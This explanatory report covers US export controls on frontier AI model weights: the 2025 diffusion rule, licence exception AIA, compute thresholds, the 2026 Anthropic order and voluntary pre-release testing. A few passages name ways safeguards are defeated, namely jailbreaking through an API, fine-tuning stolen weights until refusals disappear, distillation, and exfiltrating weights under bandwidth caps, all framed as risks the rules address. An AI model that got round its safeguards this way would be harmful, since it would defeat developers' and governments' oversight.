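# State control of frontier AI model weights through export rules, licensing and testing before release

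## Model weights, export licences and what state permission means

State control of frontier AI model weights is a government's claim that a company needs official consent before it transfers the trained core of its most capable AI models or lets certain people use them. The main examples come from the United States, and most rest on export control, the law governing which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian technology, published a rule on advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the restriction on weights as the first of its kind. Four months later the department said it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026 it nevertheless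 ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals away from two new models unless the company had a licence. The department lifted that order within three weeks, and BIS formally removed the weights control in November 2026. The White House has meanwhile set up a voluntary scheme under which officials test models before their release.

### Weights and access

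An AI model is a program that applies a long series of mathematical operations to whatever a user enters. Its designers first choose the operations and how to arrange them, which is called the architecture, and write them as code. Until the model is trained, it returns little but noise. During training, the developer feeds it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine how much each intermediate result counts. These numbers are the model weights. A toy model that estimated the price of a house from its floor area and age might have two weights, whereas a frontier model has many billions. The weights and the code together make up the working model.

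The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the 2025 diffusion rule) explains why it controls model weights but not code. Competitors can often find an architecture in published work, or reconstruct it more easily than they could train new weights. Weights come only from training, which for a frontier model takes large clusters of advanced chips. According to the bureau, developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and were still increasing it severalfold each year.

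Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing. BIS already had trouble with chips, which Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries, and it judged the risk with weights to be greater. Someone who steals weights can send copies of the file anywhere in the world at once, without having to smuggle physical goods.

Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights. They have API access, which means they send prompts over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answers. The developer can filter what goes in and out, keep records, suspend an account or switch the model off. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without any of these controls, train it further until it no longer refuses the requests its developer taught it to refuse, and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. For this reason,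 some developers keep their weights to themselves and a few chosen partners (closed-weight models), while others publish them for anyone to download (open-weight models).

BIS designed the 2025 diffusion rule to control where closed weights could be stored without placing new restrictions on API access, so that customers abroad could keep using American models whose weights stayed in secure locations.

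API access still carries some of the risk. A user may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, reported jailbreaks were the government's concern in June 2026. A rival laboratory may also use distillation, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as sending a model a massive number of questions and training another model on the answers. This gives the rival some of the original's abilities without its weights. Controlling the weights alone prevents neither, so a government that wants to prevent them has to regulate use as well.

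### How an export licence works

Congress gave BIS its power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act directs BIS to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, and to preserve America's lead in science and technology. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on which items need a licence, depending on the recipient and destination.

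Export licensing is older than the AI industry, and it is easier to explain with a rifle than with a model. An American company with an order for semi-automatic rifles from a dealer abroad first looks for the rifle on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives the broad category and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, D for software, E for technology. The 2025 diffusion rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, which classifies them as technology in the computers category.

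A control-list entry does not by itself forbid anything. BIS created separate entries for semi-automatic firearms in 2024 to track their export, and it kept them a year later when it undid most of the rule that had introduced them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the agency's reasons included its duty to report on conventional arms and its wish to focus enforcement staff on shipments that might be diverted.

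Whether the company needs a licence depends on the item's entry on the control list, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, so the same item may need a licence for one country but not for another. BIS can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is-informed" letter, without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has done this fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

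If the sale needs a licence, the company checks for a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions. If one applies, the company can export without applying for a licence. Otherwise it files an application, which BIS reviews with other departments. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has already announced. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption.

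BIS can change this default without changing the list. In 2025 it restored the review policy for firearms that had applied before 30 May 2024 but left the entries unchanged, so an exporter who read only the list would have missed the change. Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025) adds that officials may still ask for more documents and may still refuse a licence.

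American control can follow an item after it has left the country. A foreign dealer who resells American rifles to a third country is making a reexport, and he may need consent from BIS even if he has never done business in the United States. A sale to a new holder in the same country is an in-country transfer. For advanced chips, a change of use alone can require a licence under a BIS rule of November 2026, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign direct product rule extends control to goods made abroad with controlled American technology or equipment.

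The last notion, the deemed export, doesn't require anything to cross a border. If the company shows its controlled production drawings to a foreign engineer in its American factory, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The rule covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so handing the engineer a finished rifle would not count. In an AI company, the obvious case is a foreign employee who works directly with the weights. Whether a customer who only sends prompts also receives a "release" is disputed.

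All of these steps depend on an item changing hands or someone revealing a secret. BIS long advised that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and calls the November 2026 rule a significant exception to it. The older scheme suits weights fairly well, since one party can send them to another, but is a poor fit for use of a model over the internet.

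### What counts as state permission

State permission means that someone must get the government's consent before a specified act, and that officials can refuse and enforce the refusal. A licence requirement meets this definition. Several other arrangements superficially resemble state permission, and news reports often fail to distinguish them.

Some export rules require notice instead of individual approval. The 2025 diffusion rule, for example, contained a licence exception for small quantities of advanced chips, well below what a developer would need to train a frontier model. An exporter that met the conditions could ship after notifying BIS. The government learned of the transaction but had no separate decision to make.

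The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let agencies examine their most capable models before release. The agencies would have up to 30 days for their tests, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the order may "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, a developer can decline the test, and the order gives the testers no power to stop a release if the result is bad. The details of the scheme are hard to judge because the White House finalised it in August without publishing the document, the testing metrics or a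 starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Possession means having a copy of the weights, and ownership means having the legal rights in them. A thief has possession without ownership. A licence requirement gives the government neither, so the power to veto a transfer does not enable officials to run the model. If a developer applies to copy its weights to a data centre abroad and BIS refuses, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and goes on using them, while the officials have no copy to run.

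In June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by blocking both models for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic restored the service after the department relented. The order kept people from using the models for more than two weeks. To operate them itself, the government would have needed a contract, a seizure or some other power that export law does not supply.

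### Five questions for any instrument

Rules, letters, executive orders and testing agreements differ so much in form that their titles are a poor guide to how binding they are. Asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. Which object does the instrument cover? It may be a file of weights, a chip, a named model or any use of a model. The 2025 diffusion rule covered weights above a threshold and left API access free; the order of 12 June 2026 named two Anthropic models and reached their users.
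2. Which act needs consent? Export rules concern sending an item abroad or revealing it to a foreigner. They leave a company free to train a model at home and sell its use to Americans. A licence for releasing a model to anyone at all would be a much wider power.
3. Who must ask? Usually it is the exporter, but the duty can fall on a foreign holder who wants to pass the item on, or on one company that has received a letter while its competitors have not.
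4. What is the default answer? A licence requirement with a presumption of approval may amount to paperwork. With a presumption of denial it comes close to a ban.
5. What enforcement or appeal exists? Wilful violation of ECRA is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. A company can appeal a refusal inside the Commerce Department, but Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies.

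The fifth question also matters because officials can stop enforcing a rule while its text stands. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Pillsbury, another law firm, observed that this left companies to weigh the risk for themselves. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some accounts, such as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, wrongly date its end to May 2025, when the department had only announced the planned repeal.

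The dates of the Anthropic order's partial and full reversals come from CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the diffusion rule and creates ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces a planned rescission; BIS officials receive instructions not to enforce the rule | Akin Gump |
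| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs the executive order on voluntary testing | Lennett |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce orders Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Harvard Law Review |
| 26 June 2026 | Anthropic announces that it may release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations | CNA |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic announces that Commerce has lifted the controls on both models | CNA |
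| August 2026 | The White House finalises the voluntary testing framework but does not publish it | Wang |
| 19 November 2026 | A new BIS rule on chips takes effect and removes ECCN 4E091 | Morrison Foerster |

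## What the January 2025 rule required of holders of closed weights

The 2025 diffusion rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could receive. It also added the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the control list, as ECCN 4E091. Holders of these weights needed a licence or a licence exception to send them to any foreign country. They had to know where the recipient had its headquarters, where the weights would be stored and how well the building was guarded.

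### Why BIS wanted to control the weights

To justify the control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on separate 2024 assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Both agencies warned that AI could make it easier for people without expert training to develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, BIS said a model trained on chemical or biological data could give a novice laboratory protocols and help when a step failed. It also expected adversaries to use advanced models for cyberattacks, military planning and mass surveillance.

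BIS concluded that such an adversary lacks only the weights. An adversary can either obtain the developer's copy or train a model, which takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. The rule's other half, together with older limits on sales to China, aimed to keep those chips out of adversaries' reach. If those controls succeeded, adversaries could get the weights only by obtaining the developer's copy.

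BIS wrote that a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Weights are so easy to copy that officials would struggle to contain even one diversion. BIS therefore concluded that it had to examine the recipient and its security measures before the weights were exported.

These steps depend on one another. Guarding the developer's copy of the weights achieves much less if an adversary can smuggle or rent enough chips, or distil a comparable model from an American model's answers. BIS expected advanced models to spread eventually, but in stages, which would give officials time to study each generation and develop safeguards before its weights were widely held.

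BIS also had reasons not to ban all exports of the weights. Foreign companies might find valuable uses that American firms would miss, and American developers might need copies on servers abroad to give foreign customers good service. BIS considered the second reason a matter of national security because the Export Control Reform Act treats American leadership in technology as part of national security.

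### A licence for every destination

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the amended regulations required a licence to export, reexport or transfer these weights "to all destinations worldwide". The requirement applied to exports to Canada and Britain as well as to China. An American company could give the weights to another American company inside the United States without a licence, because that was not an export.

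Because the licence requirement applied worldwide, BIS could attach conditions even to exports it considered fairly safe. A licence would generally have run for four years. BIS cut that term to one year for advanced chips but not for weights, even though a recipient can copy weights but not a chip.

How officials would treat an application is harder to establish, because BIS gives two answers in the preamble, where it explains the rule. In one passage, it announces a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving these weights, reasoning that this would ensure consistent scrutiny of each recipient. Case-by-case review could also have ensured scrutiny, but under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license if they remain in doubt. This approach is easier to defend when a mistake is irreversible.

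However, BIS promises a presumption of approval for exports to 18 listed partners. Twelve are European: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The list also includes the United States because the rule uses the list to classify companies by headquarters as well as exports by destination.

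The regulatory text resolves most of the contradiction. Section 742.6(b)(14) applies the presumption of denial to end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the listed countries, so "every" was too broad. But the section does not mention approval. For chips, BIS wrote a presumption of approval for the partners into the regulation. For weights, it put that promise only in the preamble, so a Japanese applicant could cite BIS's stated intention but no regulation binding officials to it.

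The preamble and the regulation also use different tests for whether a recipient is safe. The preamble's test is where the weights are being sent, while the regulation's is where the recipient is headquartered. Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to receive weights at its data centre in Dublin. The preamble supports approval because Ireland is on the list, but the regulation sets a presumption of denial because the company is Brazilian. Only the regulation has legal force, so the company would probably have been refused. If an American company applied to send weights to its own office in Shanghai, the preamble would support denial and section 742.6(b)(14) would set no presumption.

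Most transfers among American companies and companies from partner countries could go ahead under a licence exception, so few partner companies would have needed to apply for a licence. Applications would mainly have involved recipients from other countries and partner companies that could not meet the exception's terms. BIS estimated that the whole rule, including its controls on chips, would add 800 submissions to its workload.

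### Licence exception AIA

The exception was called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), and it was the only one open to weights. An exporter could use it if the transfer met three conditions:

- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in one of the 18 partner countries or the United States.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and outside Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.
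- The facility that stored the weights complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of a set of security guidelines for data centres, supplement 10 to part 748.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a company from a partner country (what lawyers came to call "Tier 1") could receive weights anywhere outside "Tier 3", the embargoed group. A German company could therefore receive them at a data centre in Kenya, but a Kenyan company could not receive them even in Germany.

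AIA's headquarters test applies to the company that receives the weights, though summaries of the rule sometimes blur this. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes AIA as allowing exports "by companies headquartered in the U.S." and certain partners. Under that wording, an American lab could send its weights to a customer almost anywhere, which BIS wanted to prevent.

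Exporters of weights needed little contact with the government under the AIA exception. For chips only, the foreign buyer had to sign a certification, and for large orders the seller had to send it to BIS before the first shipment. AIA authorized qualifying transfers of weights in advance, so the exporter decided for itself whether a transfer met the conditions, without an official reviewing it. The exporter then kept records in case BIS asked for them.

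The conditions on storage carried most of the weight. BIS drew them largely from existing American government standards:

| Paragraph | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Building and data | Security consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services that hold federal data; a yearly attestation by an accredited outside assessor, available to BIS; protection against tampering; no windows in the server core; a roving guard patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
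| 15 | AI-specific cybersecurity | The National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems; logs of use; storage on devices that no other organisation uses; limits on how fast data can leave through any interface to the weights |
| 18 | Staff | Vetting of everyone with access; checks against American sanctions lists; no unescorted access for people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country; a programme to detect insider threats |

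The limit on outgoing data was the requirement most specific to AI. Weights are large files, so a thief who controls an interface still needs time to move them out through it. The operator had to work out how fast each interface legitimately needed to send data and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months under the cap, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API, such as one for prompting or fine-tuning the model, and had to secure that API against extraction.

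A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill a two-terabyte file. Six months contain about 15.8 million seconds, so an interface that sends more than roughly 127 kilobytes a second could leak the whole file in that time. Many home internet connections are faster than that, and a chat service with many users would send text faster too. A busy service would therefore have had to run through the narrow kind of API.

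Most of the rule's duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, but the three security paragraphs had a deadline of 15 January 2026. Exporters could therefore have used AIA for eight months by meeting only the headquarters and location conditions. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) notes that 15 May was also the last day for public comments, so companies would have had to comply before BIS could answer their objections. Because BIS had dropped enforcement in May 2025, the security deadline passed without effect.

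Even with full enforcement, the conditions would have left a gap because they applied only to exports. By BIS's reasoning, a theft from a server in California does as much damage as one from a server in Kenya. But a lab that kept its weights in the United States did not have to take any of the measures in the table unless it had volunteered for these guidelines to get easier access to chips.

### Foreign employees and cloud customers

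Under the ordinary rules on deemed exports, an American lab would have needed a licence before showing its weights to a foreign engineer in its own office. Many engineers at AI companies come from abroad, so this requirement would have hampered the labs more than any limit on foreign data centres. BIS therefore exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, such as when a British lab reveals weights to an Indian engineer in London.

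The rule's exception depended on the person's employer, so it covered a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American lab, even though license applications for exports to China faced a presumption of denial.

The exemption may not have covered interns, visiting researchers or short-term contractors, because the preamble refers to persons "employed by" such companies but the regulation uses narrower wording. The exemption also lifted only the worldwide licence requirement for weights. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, and on the face of the text it would still have required a licence for an Iranian employee.

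Cloud providers posed a different problem. Companies often train models on rented chips, and the provider hands over the finished weights when training ends. If the provider and the customer are both in the United States, the transfer is not an export. But the customer may be the American subsidiary of a company in a country that is not on the partner list, such as Singapore, and the subsidiary can send the weights to its parent in an afternoon.

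BIS responded by adding red flag 28 to its guidance on warning signs that should make a seller ask questions. It covered any provider that helped train a controlled model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. The provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider should apply for the licence itself or tell the customer to apply.

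Because of the red flag, a provider that delivered the weights without asking questions risked being accused of aiding the later, unlicensed export, and could not easily defend itself by claiming ignorance. This gave cloud companies a reason to police their customers on the government's behalf. The red flag did not create a new licence requirement or bar the subsidiary from training the model.

### Models trained outside the United States

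The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. Section 734.9(l) created a foreign direct product rule for them, using terms from manufacturing. Foreign-made goods fall under American jurisdiction if they were produced by a "complete plant", or a "major component" of one, that is subject to the EAR. Here the data centre is the plant, its advanced chips and servers are the major components, and the trained weights are the product.

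Factories in Asia make most of the chips, but these are also subject to the EAR. An older foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips made with American technology or software, and in the same document BIS extended that rule to every destination. A chip made in Taiwan with American design software was therefore subject to the EAR, and a model that a European lab trained on that chip became subject to it as a result.

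The weights remained subject to the EAR even if the lab later fine-tuned them on other hardware or quantised them (stored each number less precisely to make the file smaller).

BIS justified this reach by arguing that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when trained abroad, and that many foreign developers were using chips produced with American technology. It also asserted that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips and related equipment. If that was true, the rule would have covered nearly every foreign closed model of that size. It would not have covered a developer with enough chips from outside American jurisdiction, which gave foreign labs one more reason to look for such chips.

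A foreign lab did not need a US licence merely because its weights fell under US jurisdiction. BIS stressed that such weights were subject to the same licence requirements, exception and review policy as American weights. A lab in a partner country could use its own model, and could share it with eligible companies under licence exception AIA.

The list included ten of the European Union's 27 members but left out others, such as Poland, Austria and Portugal. A French lab could send controlled weights to a German company without an application, but a transfer to a Polish company needed an American licence, which BIS would refuse by default. On the day BIS released the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected in a joint statement to its unequal treatment of member states. Their complaint was about access to chips, where the limits would have had an effect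 sooner than those on weights.

### Five cases

Each of the following cases assumes a closed model above the threshold and a rule in full force.

**An American lab copies its weights to its own server in Ireland.** This is an export, even though the lab is sending the file to itself. The worldwide requirement applies, so the lab needs a licence or an exception. It can use exception AIA if the Irish facility meets the security conditions, because the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and is outside the embargoed group. The lab doesn't have to apply to use the exception. If the facility falls short, for instance because the weights share storage devices with another company's data, the lab has to improve it or apply for a licence. The application would benefit from the preamble's presumption of approval.

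**The same lab wants to send a copy of the weights to a Brazilian customer's data centre.** It cannot use licence exception AIA, however good the customer's security, because the customer is headquartered in Brazil. The lab must apply for a licence, and the application faces a presumption of denial.

The lab could still put the same weights on its own server in São Paulo under AIA, if the building met the conditions, and serve the customer from there. Having BIS vet its data centre would not have let the Brazilian company hold the weights itself. BIS offered approved operators, called validated end users, easier access to chips, but paragraph 8 of the guidelines for these users allowed them to store controlled weights outside the listed countries only in facilities that a company from a listed country owned or operated. A Brazilian operator could therefore qualify for a large cluster of American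 chips without being allowed to hold an American frontier model on it.

If a French lab trained a model in France on Nvidia chips, the chips would bring the finished weights under American jurisdiction. The lab would need no licence for the weights to train the model or use it on its own servers, because it would not be transferring them to anyone. Giving a copy to another French company would be an in-country transfer, subject to the worldwide licence requirement. The AIA exception would cover that transfer if the recipient's facility met American security standards, including checks of its staff against American sanctions lists. To send a copy to a bank in Morocco, the lab would need a licence from BIS, which would review the application with a presumption of denial. The United States would in effect be able to veto a sale between two foreign companies, even if no American had helped train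 the model.

**An Indian citizen works on the weights at an American lab in California.** She is a permanent employee without American residence rights. Letting her inspect the weights is a deemed export to India, which is not on the partner list. The lab would otherwise need a licence, but it is exempt because its headquarters are in the United States. If she did the same work in California for a subsidiary of an Indian company, the exemption would not apply, and the review policy would favour refusing a licence. The exemption covers only what she sees as an employee. If she sends the file to a friend's company in Bangalore, she has made an ordinary export without a licence.

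The rule imposed "no new restrictions" on API access to a model. If a user in India used a model whose weights stayed on a server in the United States or Ireland, neither the user nor the lab needed a licence. Older limits stayed in place, such as those on dealings with military users in certain countries.

BIS also assured validated data-centre operators abroad that they could offer API access and rent out chips to run models, unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. An operator in a partner country would therefore not lose this business to American competitors because of a rule that applied only abroad.

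The Indian user could customise the model, as long as the fine-tuning ran on the provider's servers and he used the result through the API. If the lab sent him the fine-tuned weights as a file, it would be exporting a controlled item to India. If he wanted the file for an Indian company, the lab would face the same presumption of denial as with the Brazilian customer.

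## Which models were covered: the compute threshold and the open-weight exemption

The licence requirements for models in the 2025 diffusion rule applied only to those under ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Two notes to the entry exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published one. To know whether it needed a licence, a company had to count its own training operations and track the models other developers, many of them Chinese, were publishing.

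### Counting to 10^26

The threshold is 10^26 operations, which 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take almost five months to reach. BIS chose this number partly because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so it was too late to control them. Those models had shown worrying capabilities, but government experts expected the next generation, at 10^26 operations, to make it much easier to threaten national security.

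A developer had to count the operations in every stage of training, including pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, and any fine-tuning afterwards, but not those used to collect and prepare the data. The entry gives a formula for a simple network with N weights. Processing one piece of data takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND. For language models the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens if it used all its weights for each one. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the count.

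BIS also counted some of the computation used to generate training data. Through distillation, a lab can train a small model on a large one's answers with far fewer operations than the large model needed. Under a technical note to the entry, if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the total. If the weights of the data-generating model were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model too.

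Suppose a lab trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on answers from its own closed model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The small model counts as at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is controlled, while the larger model stays below the threshold. The lab knows both figures, but a company that trained on answers from another developer's model would have had to guess how much compute that model took.

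The rule does not name any closed model above the threshold. A law firm's summary on Mondaq states that BIS believed no model yet met the criteria, but in explaining the weights control, BIS makes that claim only about open-weight models. Developers seldom publish how many operations they used in training, so any list depends on outside estimates. These commonly put xAI's Grok 3, released a month after the rule, above the threshold.

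### Compute as a proxy for capability

BIS wanted to control models that could do dangerous things, and called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the operations used in training. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so a company could tell in advance whether its model would need a licence, whereas it could test the model's capabilities only once the model was finished.

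The research links more compute to better performance only "given a fixed model architecture", as BIS put it. The rule needed that link to hold even as developers changed their architectures and methods, which they keep doing. Suppose that better methods halve the operations needed for a given level of performance every year. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 could be matched two years later by one that took 2.5 × 10^25, and a lab could export the newer model without a licence. BIS acknowledged this effect when it said closed models were ahead of open ones because their developers had private algorithmic advances that got more out of the same computing power.

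Test scores from 2026 are also weak evidence that training had become more efficient. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, and gave it 800 points on a combined scale. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small and cheap models, scored 749, which CAISI considered similar, so a small model had come close to the level of a recent flagship. The evidence is weak because the number of operations used to train each OpenAI model is not available. OpenAI may also have trained the small model on a larger one's output, a practice that the technical note on generated data was meant to cover.

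Reasoning models pose a different problem because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when they can take more steps. The rule did not count this extra computation because it happens when someone uses the model. Evaluators do have to account for it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting and limited the tokens each model could use in its agentic tests so that the scores would be comparable. Someone who stole the weights could use as much computation as their hardware allowed.

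Training reasoning models did count toward the compute threshold. Developers typically have the model attempt many problems and reward successful attempts, so it learns from text it has generated itself. If this stage took up more than ten percent of the training operations, the technical note would apparently have required developers to also count the computation used to generate the attempts.

The number of operations used to train a model also doesn't measure what the model is good at. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the visible part of a website. British and American government evaluators found it much weaker at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that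 it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A measure of general performance would have been a poor guide to the danger that concerned BIS.

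Compute is still an easy way to identify models that deserve a closer look, but BIS also used it to decide which models needed a licence. Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations needed one and those just below did not, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous capability in them.

### Note 1: published weights and what companies build on them

Note 1 to the entry exempted published weights, those of open-weight models, from the control, though the legal meaning of "published" is complicated. The note also exempted closed models that a company had derived from published weights, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit.

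Accounts of that limit differ. The control-list entry near the end of the Bureau of Industry and Security's document sets it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. This figure is the right one because the entry is the part with legal force. The document's preamble gives 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. That appears to be a slip, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. The summary on Mondaq gives 10^25 operations or 10 percent.

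The 25 percent refers to the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model. An example shows why the correct figure matters. A company downloads the best open-weight model, which has one trillion weights and took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The example assumes that matching this model with published methods would take the same number. The company trains it on a further 3.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10^25 operations by the 6ND formula, and keeps the resulting model private. The total is 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

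A quarter of 8 × 10^25 is 2 × 10^25. The entry's flat figure of 2.5 × 10^25 is higher, so it sets the limit. The company is within that limit and can export the weights freely. The limit would be 2 × 10^25 under the preamble's figures and 10^25 under the law firm's, so a company that relied on either would have concluded that its weights were controlled.

Most fine-tuning is far smaller than this. If the company trained the same model on a billion tokens of its own documents, it would use 6 × 10^21 operations, about one four-thousandth of the limit.

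The percentage would have mattered more as open models grew. Once matching the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could have put a quarter of that, 10^26, into its private version without losing the exemption. BIS considered the same amount of computation dangerous in a model trained from scratch.

### Note 2: closed models behind the best open one

BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download a better one. In the preamble, it promised not to require a licence for closed models weaker than the strongest open model, whichever country that model came from. It left the comparison to the AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025) and the Department of Energy.

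The entry makes this comparison of power by counting operations again. Officials would first identify the most advanced published model from "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests for AI models. They would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Note 2 exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than that. BIS added that this number should not fall as methods improved, so that companies could be certain an exempt model would stay exempt.

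The number of training operations is an unreliable measure of capability here, as it is at the main threshold. Suppose that matching the best open model takes 2 × 10^26 operations. A lab with good private methods might use 1.8 × 10^26 to train a closed model that is better than any published one, and Note 2 would exempt it. A less efficient lab might use 5 × 10^26 to train a model no better than the open one, and its weights would remain controlled even though an equally capable model was available to everyone. The release of an equally capable open model would therefore have freed a closed model from control only if the closed model's developer had trained it about as efficiently as published methods allowed.

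A company could decide for itself whether its model was exempt only if BIS had issued guidance, or if the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department had published a technical opinion. Otherwise it had to ask BIS to classify the model.

The note's reasoning is sound for a closed model that is worse than the open one at everything. It is weaker for a closed model that falls behind on average but keeps a lead in cyberattacks or biology, because a hostile government would still have a reason to steal it.

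### How long control would have lasted

Under Note 2, control of a closed model would therefore have lasted roughly as long as its lead over open models. Government evaluators in the United States and Britain have tried to measure that lead.

CAISI scores models with a method from school testing, treating the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from all the results. Each additional 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI compared the open model's score with those of earlier American models and estimated a lag of about eight months.

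DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any scores, and it included non-public ones, which developers can't prepare for. One of these, PortBench, requires models to rewrite software in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, although the two were only six points apart on a well-known set of science questions.

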